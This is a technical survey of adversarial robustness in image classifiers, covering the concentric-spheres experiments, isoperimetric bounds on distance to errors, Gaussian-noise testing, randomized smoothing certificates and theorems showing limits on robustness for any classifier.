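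Robust learning can also take no more examples than ordinary learning if the requirement is slightly weaker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers classifiers that must withstand all but a small fraction of the perturbations around each input. For some sets of classifiers, this requires no extra examples, however small the fraction. Learning to withstand every perturbation can be impossible with any number of examples if the learner must choose a classifier from the set. A learner that may return a vote among classifiers, as in the method of Hanneke and Shaeiri, can do it for any set with a finite VC dimension.

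## Neural networks separating two concentric spheres

With the Gaussian classes, an attacker can sometimes defeat even the best possible classifier. Gilmer and colleagues chose a problem that has a perfect solution, so every mistake is due to the model. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, drawn uniformly from one of two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. Each sphere is equally likely to be chosen, and the model has to tell which one the point is on.

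Comparing a point's distance from the origin with 1.15 always gives the right answer, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes that answer. Researchers later used the same data to test theories of generalisation, for instance in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021).

### Rare errors close to typical points

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training ran for a million steps with 50 new points at each step, for a total of 50 million points. The network's loss on fresh points fell below 10⁻⁹. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors, which gives 95% confidence that the error rate on each sphere is below about 3 in 10 million.

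The search for errors started from a random point on the inner sphere and moved it in small steps that raised the network's loss. Each step ended by rescaling the point to length 1, so it stayed on the inner sphere and kept its true label. The search stopped at the first point that the network assigned to the outer sphere. The mean distance from the starting point to the error was 0.18. By comparison, reaching the outer sphere takes a move of at least 0.3, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. The search doesn't always find the nearest error, so the mean distance to the nearest error may be smaller than 0.18.

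A two-dimensional slice through the centre shows the spheres as two concentric circles. In a slice along random directions, the network's boundary was close to a third circle halfway between them. In a slice that included a direction found by the search, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently assigned some points more than 2 from the centre to the inner sphere. In one slice, through two such directions, the network misclassified the outer sphere's entire circle. The network could misclassify this circle and still score perfectly on 10 million random points, because a circle and its close surroundings make up a vanishingly small share of a sphere in 500 dimensions.

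Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10. Below 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the fully trained networks, although this does not prove that none exist. At 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error settled near 0.7.

### A network whose boundary is an ellipsoid

Nobody can write down the error set of the ReLU network. A simpler model, which Gilmer and colleagues call the quadratic network, makes this possible. It has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs, and it adds up the results. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, its score for a point z is

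α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² − 1

and it assigns the point to the outer sphere if the score is positive. The boundary is therefore an ellipsoid, and the coefficients αᵢ set the lengths of its axes.

On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum in the score is a weighted average of the coefficients. If no coefficient exceeds 1, the average can't either, and the network makes no errors there. If some αᵢ exceeds 1, the network misclassifies the point at distance 1 along that axis. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.3² = 1.69, and the same reasoning requires every coefficient to be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network classifies both spheres perfectly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

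A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units reached a perfect solution when every training step used new points, as for the ReLU network. With a fixed training set of a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million random points, but its solution was not perfect because most of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. The paper's main text gives 325 such coefficients and an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while the caption to its histogram of the coefficients gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

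Such a low error rate is possible because a random point depends on all the coefficients at once. A random point on the sphere can be produced by drawing d independent standard normal values uᵢ and rescaling the result to length 1. A point on the inner sphere is then an error when the sum of (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. With hundreds of terms, this sum is roughly normal, and since each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2,

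error rate on the inner sphere ≈ Φ( Σ(αᵢ − 1) / √(2Σ(αᵢ − 1)²) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose that 250 coefficients equal 0.4 and the other 250 equal 1.2. Every one of them is wrong. But the numerator is −100 and the denominator is about 14, so an error requires a deviation of 7 standard deviations, with a probability below 10⁻¹². The outer sphere gives a similarly small figure.

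An attacker can find errors more easily. A typical inner point has half of its squared length in the directions with coefficient 1.2, and the network misclassifies the point once that share exceeds three quarters. Rotating the point by 15 degrees, a distance of only 0.26 along the sphere, brings the share to that threshold.

Training can introduce errors into a network that starts with none. Gilmer and colleagues initialized a quadratic network with all its coefficients in the permitted range, so it classified every point correctly. It was not fully confident, however, so training could still reduce the loss. Further training lowered the average loss on test points, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, and the network's output at those points hardly depends on any single coefficient.

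A network can also be very accurate while ignoring much of its input. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can respond to at most half of the directions, so it always misclassifies outer points that lie along the directions it ignores. But its estimated error rates were only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* concludes that it is harder to train a network to find the exact boundary than to be right almost all the time, and adds that a person would not need a million points to notice that the points have only two lengths.

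Other learning methods can avoid the problem with much less data. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) linked training points that lie within a chosen distance of each other and derived features from the resulting graph. They proved that this works well on the two spheres. In 500 dimensions, two random inner points are typically 1.41 apart, two outer points 1.84, and an inner and an outer point 1.64. These distances explain why the method can work, and also why copying the label of the nearest training example fails badly. The nearest example to a new outer point is almost always an inner one, so copying its label classifies nearly every point as inner.

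### The largest possible distance to an error

The closeness of the errors can be explained without the details of any network. Suppose a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, a polar cap has the lowest robust error of any error set of that size at every perturbation size, and therefore the largest mean distance d(E).

It remains to work out that distance for a cap. The height of a random point above the equator is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. A cap that covers a share μ of the sphere therefore starts at height z/√d, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the normal quantile of the model's accuracy. Most points are near height 0 and have to climb about that far to reach the cap. For any error set of size μ, then,

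d(E) ≤ about z/√d

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the typical distance to an error requires z = 4.65, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, roughly 6,000 times lower.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest mean distance, d = 500 | Largest mean distance, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
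| 1% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, the error rate must fall to 1 in 100 million before the distance to the nearest error can be as large as a 1% error rate allows in 500 dimensions. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses the same property of caps to calculate how robust a classifier on these spheres can be, and compares its own method with that limit.

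The ReLU network stays within the limit. At an error rate of 3 in 10 million, the highest that its test result makes plausible, the limit is 0.22, and the measured distance was 0.18. Geometry explains only part of the contrast with 100 dimensions. At a fixed error rate, going from 100 to 500 dimensions divides the limit by 2.2, but the measured distance fell from 0.7 to 0.18, a factor of almost 4. If the search came close to the nearest errors, a distance of 0.7 in 100 dimensions means an error rate below one in a trillion, so the network in 100 dimensions had learned the problem far better than the one in 500.

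Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks in 500 dimensions to see how close they would come to the limit. The networks were of three types: the small ReLU network, the quadratic network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. Training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. They measured each network several times during training, while it still made enough errors to count. The mean distance to the nearest error was always close to the largest possible for the network's error rate at that moment. A few networks seemed to exceed the limit, which Gilmer and colleagues attributed to noise in the measurements of both distance and error rate.

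In the range that could be checked, the networks' errors were about as far from typical points on the sphere as errors of that total size can be, rather than scattered across it in thin regions. Moving them much further away would have required a lower error rate, because a better-shaped boundary would have added almost no distance.

The same inequality implies that a typical error is also close to a correctly classified point, because those points cover most of the sphere when a model is reasonably accurate. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that errors found by an attacker are not a special class on this dataset and cannot be detected by any mark of tampering.

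### Whether vulnerability and test error are one problem

If the sphere is a good guide to real data, making models robust and making them accurate are the same task. A commenter named catherio raised this idea on the forum LessWrong in 2018, in a discussion under the post *critch on career advice for junior ai x risk concerned*. Catherio wrote that some researchers had begun to think that adversarial vulnerability and test error "may not even be two separate problems". Catherio believed that any model that is built mainly from linear units and learns a boundary in high dimensions is vulnerable to small perturbations if it makes any errors at all.

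Another commenter replied that this depends on the shape of the misclassified region, and compared the errors to red dots on a white sheet. A few big dots leave most of the sheet far from any red, while the same amount of red spread out in tiny dots leaves most of it close to some. The commenter added that this comparison might be misleading in high dimensions.

In 500 dimensions, even a single round patch of errors covering 1% of the sphere's surface is only about 0.10 from a typical point. The bound forces errors to be close to typical points only when the error rate isn't extremely small. For example, a model that errs only within 0.5 of one particular point on the sphere has an error rate below 10⁻⁸³, and a typical point is about 1 away from that region.

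The reply is much stronger for real images, and the best evidence for it comes from Gilmer and colleagues themselves. They looked for an error set in MNIST that has a probability of 1% and is as far as possible from typical images. They placed a flat boundary across the direction in which the images vary most, so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. The region beyond the boundary also held 1% of the test images, and the mean distance to it was 6.59. They compared this region with the errors of two networks, one of them another group's published, adversarially trained model, and with a region cut off along a direction in which the images hardly vary.

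| Error set on MNIST | Share of images in it | Mean L2 distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Region beyond a boundary across the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Errors of an adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Errors of an ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Region beyond a boundary across a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |

An L2 distance of 6.59 is equivalent to turning 43 pixels from black to white, and 1.3 to turning fewer than two. The last region contains a hundredth as many images as the first and is almost 80 times closer to a typical image. This contrast can't occur on the sphere, because its points vary equally in every direction. A flat boundary that cuts off a share μ of a roughly normal distribution lies z standard deviations from the centre, with the standard deviation measured perpendicular to the boundary. On the unit sphere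 in 500 dimensions, that standard deviation is always 0.045. In MNIST, about 100 of the 784 directions account for most of the variation, so the standard deviation can be large or close to zero, depending on the direction.

The region at 6.59 is artificial, not the error set of a trained model. It rules out a theorem that every error set of probability 1% must lie closer than this distance to a typical digit. A theorem about the error sets that networks learn could still be stronger. The adversarially trained network is more direct evidence against the single-problem view, because it made twice as many errors as the ordinary network, yet they were almost four times as far away. Its estimated distance of 5.0 is probably somewhat too high, because attacks can miss the nearest error, but Gilmer and colleagues judged that the gain was at least partly real.

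The search on the spheres covered only points that the data distribution can produce, whereas an ordinary attack on an image can change the pixels in any way. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that this freedom matters a great deal when the data fill only a low-dimensional surface, because many directions then lead off it. A model can classify every point on the surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it.

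A boundary at radius 1.001 separates the two spheres without error, but moving any point on the inner sphere outward by slightly more than 0.001 carries it across. A boundary at radius 1.15 also has zero test error, so test error can't be used to choose between them. The most robust boundary also depends on how perturbations are measured. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the boundary most robust to L-infinity perturbations is not a sphere. By their formula, in 500 dimensions it comes within an L2 distance of about 0.03 of the inner sphere, while the boundary most robust to L2 perturbations stays 0.15 away.

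Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the two kinds of error separately. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Since they knew the settings used to make each image, they could attack a classifier by changing the settings, which always gives another genuine letter, or by changing the pixels directly. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and test error fell, attacks through the settings succeeded less often, while the success rate of attacks on the pixels barely changed.

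They also looked for the genuine letter closest to each image produced by a pixel attack, keeping the typeface and the letter fixed. This was almost always the image the attack had started from, so the attack had moved away from the surface of genuine letters at nearly a right angle. A network can learn more about that surface from additional training examples, but there is no obvious reason they should correct its behaviour in directions that the examples never vary in.

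The result has some weak points. Stutz and colleagues knew the true surface only for the artificial letters. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they had to approximate it with generative models, and the link between test error and attacks on the surface was less clear for clothing. The pixel attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit large enough that it could hide differences between networks. But on the faces they also measured the average size of the perturbations and reached the same conclusion.

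Stutz and colleagues' findings support catherio's claim for errors among genuine inputs, which include all the errors in the sphere experiment. The findings count against it for ordinary pixel attacks, where the training method made more difference than the amount of data. Networks trained on perturbed letters resisted attack better than ordinarily trained networks but needed 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to match their accuracy.

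## Random noise and worst-case perturbations of the same image

The bound on the spheres relied on knowing the distribution of the inputs, and nobody knows the distribution of photographs. We do know the distribution of noisy copies of a single photograph if we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every coordinate, because the copies then follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the photograph. We can easily measure the share of copies that a model gets wrong, and for some shapes of the error set, this share determines how far the photograph is from the nearest error.

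### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose the error set is a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary, and the boundary is at distance D from the image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part is Gaussian with standard deviation s in any number of dimensions, so the error rate under noise is

q = 1 − Φ(D/s)

and therefore

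D = s · Φ⁻¹(1 − q)

With s = 0.1 and q = 1%, the normal quantile is 2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. The noise has length about s√d, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a 224 × 224 colour image. A typical noisy copy of the larger image is therefore about 170 times as far from the original as the nearest error is. The gap between random and chosen perturbations of a linear score is similar.

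The distance to the boundary grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At s = 0.1, an error rate of one in a million puts the boundary only 0.48 away. A boundary at 1.74, the L2 length of the usual perturbation on CIFAR-10, would give an error rate below 10⁻⁶⁷, which no test could measure. With s = 0.5, the same boundary gives one error in about 4,000 copies. Testing with noise can therefore only find errors at distances up to a few times s.

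### Error sets of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no assumption about the model. If an error set has probability q under the noise, and q is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ s · Φ⁻¹(1 − q)

with equality when the error set is a half-space. This is the Gaussian counterpart of the spherical-cap bound. At s = 0.1 and q = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23, however the errors are arranged.

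The inequality does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Suppose a model with CIFAR-10 inputs errs on exactly the points more than 5.71 from the clean image. About 1% of noisy copies are that far away. A typical copy is about 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the inequality, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. The nearest error can also be much closer to the clean image than 0.23, because a tiny patch of errors beside the image has almost no effect on the error rate under noise.

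Even slight curvature of the boundary can greatly change the error rate under noise. Suppose the boundary is 0.23 from the image and forms part of a sphere of radius 67, which is more than the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 pixel cube. Noise with s = 0.1 moves a copy about 5.5 sideways, and over that distance the boundary departs from a flat one by 0.23. About half of the noisy copies are errors if the boundary curves around the image, and only about two in a million if it curves away, compared with 1% for a flat boundary.

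Paiton and colleagues measured this curvature for networks trained on CIFAR-10. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Near the images, the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tended to curve away on average, which would make the half-space formula overestimate the distance to an error. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

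### Measurements on image classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) checked the half-space formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some networks had ordinary training, others were trained with Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training.

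For each test image, the noise level was set so that 1% of the noisy copies were misclassified. An attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss was then used to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications is flat, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times the noise level, and for most images it was close to this value. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction. Its errors were further away than predicted, though the attack may have overestimated these distances.

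The formula fits individual images less closely. At a noise level of 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted as a success, the attack found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri" (a lemur).

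Ford and colleagues also tested the isoperimetric inequality directly. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each image and searched for the error nearest to each copy. For all five networks, the median distance was close to the maximum that the error rate allows. Such a network can only move its errors further from noisy copies by making fewer errors in noise, which accounted for most of the gain from adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

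Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to the original image as one would expect from the error rates in noise, so explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped decision boundary. Adversarial training also improved accuracy in noise, and training with noise moderately improved resistance to attack. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small perturbations without doing better in noise. Ford and colleagues attributed this to a boundary that is far from flat.

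Results differ for other kinds of damage to an image. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. Training with noise also does not eliminate errors on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at s = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

Ford and colleagues recommend testing accuracy in random noise as an easy check on proposed defences. Several published defences had only made errors harder for gradient-based attacks to find, and none of them improved accuracy in noise.

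### A guarantee from a majority vote

The same formula can guarantee that there are no errors near an image if the classifier is replaced by a vote. In randomised smoothing, a base classifier f labels many noisy copies of the input, and the smoothed classifier g returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P[f(x + noise) = c]

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an L2 length below

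R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the vote. With two classes this becomes s · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the winner gets 99% of the votes at s = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.23.

The proof asks which base classifier would make a given perturbation most damaging. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all base classifiers that give the winning class probability p_A before the shift, the one that gives it the lowest probability afterwards has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability after the shift is

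Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/s)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below s · Φ⁻¹(p_A). No larger radius is possible from these probabilities alone, because the base classifier might really have that flat boundary.

The guarantee covers only the vote. The base classifier can have an error 0.01 from the image, and the winning class can be wrong.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8s. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images because ordinary training doesn't include such images. Their ImageNet results were as follows.

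| Noise level s | Accuracy without attack | Certified L2 radius | Images classified correctly and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing a noise level for each input and reports good results at both small and large radii, which no single level achieved.

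Certifying images by sampling also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead trains a second network to predict the votes, with a calibration step that keeps a statistical guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, which made certification almost ten times faster. It also certified 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations whose absolute changes add up to 3, while the best earlier method in its comparison certified 29.2%.

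### Why the radius shrinks for changes to every pixel

The certified L-infinity radius depends directly on d, although the L2 radius does not. A change of ε in every coordinate has L2 length ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. On a 224 × 224 colour image, R = 1 covers a change of 0.0026 per coordinate, about two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Certifying the usual 8/255 requires R = 12.2. With 100,000 copies, reaching this radius requires a noise level of at least 3.2 on pixels that run from 0 to 1.

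Other kinds of noise don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) gives a short proof of this for noise that is independent in each coordinate. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the coordinates. The noise typically changes this sum by s√d, while an attacker who adds ε to every coordinate changes it by εd. The attacker can therefore overturn the vote once ε is of order s/√d. For two classes and a 99% vote, the paper's bound on the radius is 7.1s/√d, only about three times what Gaussian noise gives.

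Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extended the limit to every noise distribution. They proved that to certify a fixed L-infinity radius for every base classifier, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of pixels. Such a guarantee requires noisy copies of the original image to be hard to tell from noisy copies of the attacked one. An L-infinity attacker can move the image a distance of ε√d in many perpendicular directions, so the noise has to be wide in all of them.

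Smoothing may still work for large images, depending on what the extra pixels contain. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. If a 224 × 224 picture is just an enlarged 56 × 56 one, averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels divides the noise by 4, so s can be 4 times as large. The L2 radius and √d then both grow by a factor of 4, and the L-infinity radius stays the same. But this doesn't work if the class depends on fine detail that averaging would remove.

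The limits also assume that the method's only information about the base classifier is how often it is right under noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit under this assumption. It also describes an algorithm that improved the radius by using much more information about the base classifier, but was 100 times slower. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses how much such extra information can help in high dimensions.

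### Noise tests that find nothing

A test with random noise can also miss a model's vulnerability to worst-case perturbations. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues study two classes that each lie in a ball of radius 1. The centres of the balls are 2m apart, where m is small, so the balls overlap heavily. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. Almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies near the equator parallel to this boundary, so nearly every point is on the correct side, about m from the boundary.

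If the points are spread uniformly in each ball, their theorems give three bounds:

- The test error is at most ½(1 − m²)^(d/2).
- The share of inputs that no perturbation of length δ can turn into an error is at most ½(1 − (δ − m)²)^(d/2), for δ between m and 1 + m.
- A random perturbation from a ball of radius δ, with δ above m, causes an error with probability at most (1 − (m/(1 + δ))²)^(d/2).

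For m = 0.1 and the dimension of a 224 × 224 colour image, a chosen perturbation of length 0.11 changes the answer for more than 99.9% of inputs. A random perturbation from a ball of radius 1 causes an error with probability below 10⁻⁸¹. More general versions of these results have been proved for curved boundaries and other distributions.

They also tested trained networks, trying 2,000 random perturbations on each image where a gradient attack had succeeded. They drew these from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length. With a radius of twice that length, at least one perturbation caused an error on only 0.17% of test images in the median two-class CIFAR-10 task. At ten times the length, the figure was 41%, but for two ImageNet networks it was only 2.5% and 1.4%.

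If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, each random perturbation would cross it with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is far too low to explain the 41%. However, the attack searched in only one direction, and the boundary may be closer in another. About one perturbation in 2,000 would cross a flat boundary at 60% of the distance the attack found.

### Whether the two results conflict

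The theorems of Sutton and colleagues are consistent with the half-space formula. As d grows, Ford and colleagues fix the size of the noise in each coordinate, so its total length grows like √d, whereas Sutton and colleagues fix the total length, so the noise in each coordinate shrinks like 1/√d. The table applies the half-space formula under both conventions to a flat boundary at distance 0.23 from the image.

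| Coordinates, d | Error rate with s = 0.1 | Error rate with noise of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,072 | 1% | below 10⁻³⁷ |
| 150,528 | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰ |

Sutton and colleagues warn that noise with a fixed L-infinity size behaves differently. They also construct a case in which noise of fixed length reveals errors in any dimension d. The classes are two halves of one ball with no gap between them, so a typical point is only about 1/√d from the boundary, close enough for the noise to reach it.

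They argue that methods using random noise to detect or certify robustness need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This is true of finding a base classifier's errors with noise of fixed length. But smoothing doesn't have to find any errors, because its guarantee is about the vote, and the number of samples it needs for a given L2 radius and noise level doesn't depend on d. For a fixed L-infinity radius, the number does grow exponentially with d. At s = 0.5, certifying a change of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image would take more than 10¹³⁰ samples.

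Recent tests show that small random noise reveals little about the effect of worst-case perturbations. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 models. The table gives its results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 in each coordinate. The noise columns cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise, and the attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

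| Training | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Correct under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The smaller noise has a standard deviation of 0.017. By the half-space formula, an error rate of 1% at that level puts the boundary about 0.04 away, while an attack of 8/255 per coordinate can move the image up to 1.74. A network can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies and still fail under every attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves accuracy under noise too, but that training for noise does little against attacks. Ford and colleagues had found that noise training helped moderately, but they used noise levels of up to 0.4, more than 20 times as high.

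## Limits that hold for every classifier, tested on real images

Adversarial training makes networks much harder to attack, but their accuracy under attack stays well below their ordinary accuracy. Better training might close that gap, unless the distribution of the inputs rules out a robust classifier. Several theorems give conditions on that distribution under which no classifier can be robust, however it was trained. Researchers have since measured whether images meet those conditions.

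### A limit for inputs on a sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved the simplest of these theorems in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and belong to several classes. Take any class to which the classifier gives at most half of the sphere. (All classes but one must meet this condition, since two classes can't both have more than half.) Call an input from this class safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no perturbation of size ε or less changes the label. The proof has four steps:

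1. The classifier gives at least half of the sphere to other classes. Call this part the complement.
2. Add to the complement every point within ε of it. By the isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged set covers at least as much as a half-sphere enlarged by ε, which leaves out at most √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the surface.
3. A safe input is more than ε away from the complement, so it lies in the part left out.
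4. Suppose the class is nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread over the sphere. The probability that an input from the class lands in the part left out is then at most V times that part's share of the surface.

Together these give

share of safe inputs ≤ V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

The distances here are measured along the surface. The straight line between two points is slightly shorter, so the theorem also holds for L2 perturbations. Unlike the bound for the concentric spheres, the theorem doesn't depend on a model's error rate. It applies even to a perfect classifier, because an input is unsafe if a small perturbation can move it into another class's region.

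If the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere (V = 1), at most about 1.3 in 10 million inputs are safe with 3,072 coordinates and ε = 0.1. The bound grows in proportion to V, and once V exceeds about 7.4 million, it no longer limits how many inputs can be safe.

Crowding of V = 7.4 million is very mild in 3,072 dimensions. A class spread evenly over a polar cap has this V when the edge of the cap is only about 5 degrees from the equator. If the classifier's boundary is on the equator, every input in the cap is at least 0.09 from it. A class can therefore fill a cap that looks almost like a half-sphere and still be safe from perturbations nearly as large as 0.1.

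### The same limit for pixel values

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube. The set that grows least when enlarged has no single shape in a cube, because the best shape depends on the volume and on the distance. Shafahi and colleagues therefore borrowed the inequality for Gaussian distributions. If we replace each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector by its percentile, the result is spread evenly over the cube. This replacement shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, so a set in the cube grows at least as fast as a Gaussian half-space does over a distance 2.5 times as long. For L2 perturbations, this gives

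share of safe inputs ≤ U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. The theorem as published has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof supports only π. The difference is large. At ε = 1.74, the L2 length that the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation can reach, the corrected bound leaves at most 7 in a million inputs safe when U = 1, and the published one 5 in 10 billion.

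The formula does not include the number of coordinates, d, but dimension still matters. The diagonal of the cube has length √d, so as d grows, a perturbation of fixed length becomes smaller compared with typical distances between inputs.

U = 1 describes images of pure static, in which every value is random and independent of the others. At ε = 1.74, the bound no longer rules out robustness once U exceeds about 150,000. A class of static images would have a U that high if its images used only 99.6% of the range of each of their 3,072 values. Such a class would not necessarily be robust.

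For L-infinity perturbations, the cube theorem is too weak to be useful. No proof could do much better, because a classifier that only checks whether one pixel is brighter than mid-grey changes its answer on just 6% of static images when every pixel is changed by 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues obtained a stronger result for attackers who may change a few values by any amount. Changing k of the d values leaves at most 2U · exp(−k²/d) of a class safe. With U = 1, an attacker who changes 200 of 3,072 values can therefore fool the classifier on all but about 4 inputs in a million.

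They also discuss two possible ways around the theorem. If the images of a class lie on a surface of lower dimension, U is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. An attacker could make U finite by first adding a little random noise, which spreads the class over a region with positive volume, but U may still be enormous. A classifier could also refuse to label most of the cube, but an attacker could still push images into the unlabelled region. This would make the classifier less useful without producing a wrong label.

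### Smooth generators and concentrated distributions

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the density assumption with one about how images arise. They assumed that a generator turns a vector of k independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and that a small change to the vector makes only a small change to the image. Take a classifier that gives no class more than half of the images. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most vectors are close to a vector whose image gets a different label, and the generator carries this closeness over to the images. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length η changes the label of at least

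1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

of all images. At η = 2L this is 83%. With k = 100 and L = 1, and with the images scaled to have the same typical length as the vectors, such a perturbation is about a fifth as long as the image.

The theorem uses the prediction-change definition. It implies that accurate classifiers are vulnerable to many of the same perturbations. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, a single perturbation of length η changes both their answers on at least the share of images given by the formula, minus 2δ.

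Fawzi and colleagues applied the theorem to real images by training generators with k = 100 on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10. For house numbers, the theorem implies that at least a quarter of the images change label under a perturbation no longer than 36% of a typical image's length. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 10%. The networks they tested were far less robust than the theorem allows. A quarter of the CIFAR-10 images changed label within 0.02% of the typical length for an ordinary network, 500 times below the limit, and within 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, 50 times below it.

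A simple improvement follows from their work, in which the classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can make. Arbitrary perturbations then have to be at least half as long as those that turn one generated image into another, which are the only kind the theorem counts. For the ordinary network, perturbations of that kind had to be about 0.6% of the typical length, so the figure for arbitrary perturbations would rise from 0.02% to at least about 0.3%.

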